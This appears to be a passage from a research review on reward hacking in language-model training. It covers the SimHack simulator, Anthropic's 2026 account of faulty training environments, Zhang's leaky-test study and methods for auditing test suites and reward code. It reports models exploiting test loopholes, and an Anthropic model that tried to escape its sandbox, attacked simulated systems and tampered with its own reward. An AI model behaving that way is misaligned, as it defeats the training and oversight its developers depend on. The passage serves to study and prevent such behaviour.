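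Deng and colleagues recorded the training step at which at least half of the model's attempts were hacks. This step varied widely between training recipes, even with the same loophole and starting model. Models that hacked more often before training did not necessarily reach it sooner. Models tended to reach it earlier when training began with easy problems, and when they made more attempts at each problem.

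A model is more likely to produce a hack at least once if it makes more attempts. If 1% of its attempts contain a hack, the chance that at least one does is about 15% with 16 attempts and about 47% with 64. Once the hack earns a reward, training makes it more likely.

SimHack is a simulator that predicts this process from a few cheaper training runs. For each problem, it keeps a set of probabilities $S_t$ that an attempt at step $t$ will be correct, a hack or something else. It samples a batch of outcomes $B_t$ and updates the probabilities according to

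$$S_{t+1} \propto \alpha(B_t) \odot S_t + \beta(B_t).$$

The factor $\alpha$ strengthens or weakens each existing tendency separately, and $\beta$ adds new ones. Both depend on the whole batch, so a successful hack on one problem can raise the probability of hacking on others.

Deng and colleagues fitted the simulator to ten runs of a small model and predicted the halfway point for eight new recipes on a larger one. The typical error was 11%, compared with 24% for an estimate from five real runs of the same recipe. They then used the simulator to choose four promising orders for the training problems. In real training, hacking became dominant 97% later on average than with four ordinary orders. The loophole was still there, so a better recipe delays hacking but doesn't replace fixing the loophole. The experiments covered only small models and two kinds of loophole.

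Deng and colleagues justify their approach partly by citing *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) by Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models. The document describes problems with Anthropic's training environments, each of which includes the task, the verifier and the surroundings in which the model works. In spring 2026, Anthropic was creating environments faster than it could vet them, and "reward hacks and misconfigurations started outpacing our ability to filter or fix them".

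The wording covers more than loopholes, since misconfigurations include set-ups that accidentally trained models on their own written reasoning. Anthropic had also already responded to the situation it was describing. In April, it froze all changes to its production environments for about a month, rebuilt its review process and flagged more than 10% of the environments for repair.

Anthropic found that its reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings from automated monitors as false alarms, which left faulty environments in training for longer. In September, after more incidents had come to light, Anthropic wrote that it had renewed its efforts to fix and remove such environments, and that reducing reward hacking becomes harder as models advance.

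Anthropic trained a large model on 80 real environments that earlier models had hacked or reviewers had found hackable, to see how leaving such environments unrepaired could affect a model. In simulated scenarios, this model tried to escape its sandbox, attacked simulated computer systems and tampered with its own reward. The company's public models did not misbehave to the same degree in the same simulations.

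A smaller experiment found almost no harm from faulty tests. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 250 short Python problems. One group of runs used the problems' original tests, about three per problem, which accept some wrong programs. The other used about a hundred automatically generated tests per problem. Everything else was the same, and Zhang registered the main analysis before seeing the data.

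After 400 training steps, the runs with stricter tests were 0.2 percentage points ahead on new problems. The statistical upper limit for the difference was 0.75 points, and Zhang had decided in advance to treat anything within 1.5 points as negligible. For models from two other families, the tests leaked in broadly similar places and ways.

Zhang examined all 2,821 programs that had earned a reward from the original tests but failed the stricter ones, and about 48% were definitely wrong. Much of the remainder reflected quirks of the test suites. But the share of wrongly rewarded programs didn't grow during training, and the untrained model was already making the same mistakes. The model seems to have kept making unintentional errors that the tests happened to miss, rather than learning to exploit gaps in the tests.

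This may explain the difference from SimHack and Anthropic's experiment, in which the loophole offered a shortcut that worked on many problems. A wrong program that passes three weak tests for one problem doesn't help with the next. Zhang's models were also small and were trained briefly. The result is good evidence that a false acceptance isn't always dangerous, but we can't infer much from it about what a large model would do over a long training run.

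### What running the code adds to reading it

Zhang could predict which problems would reward incorrect solutions. He sampled 16 solutions per problem from the model before training and counted how many passed the loose tests but failed the strict ones. This count had a correlation of 0.80 with the rewards wrongly given during training. The method only requires running the tests on answers the model is likely to give, without having to understand the tests.

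Running code is most useful for narrow questions, such as whether a suite accepts the gold patch or rejects a particular wrong one. In the audits above, people and models who relied on reading got both of these questions wrong. Running code is also cheap. The attacks by Sonnet 5.5 and the comparisons with the gold patch in Rajan's main study cost $14.36 in model fees and took a few hours of computing.

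But it can't show what a task is supposed to require, so a person or a model still had to compare each patch's behaviour with the description. Of the 169 patches in the SWE-agent-LM data that behaved differently on a case from the description, the first review classified 60 as wrong, 91 as harmless and 18 as unclear. In 15 of the harmless cases, the patch followed the description more closely than the reference solution did.

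Robot reward code has no gold patch, but an auditor can still run it without training an agent, for example to catch a reversed term like the one in REvolve's driving program. An auditor could also borrow the method of spoiling correct outputs by making a recording of a good run worse in known ways and checking that the return falls. PROF does a limited version of this, but only to rank programs.

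Finding behaviour that nobody anticipated requires something that searches for ways to exploit the reward code, and an agent trained on that code is the natural choice. Eureka already trains such agents, which is the most compute-intensive part of an audit. But it judges them by fitness alone, which is equivalent to accepting every patch that passes the tests.
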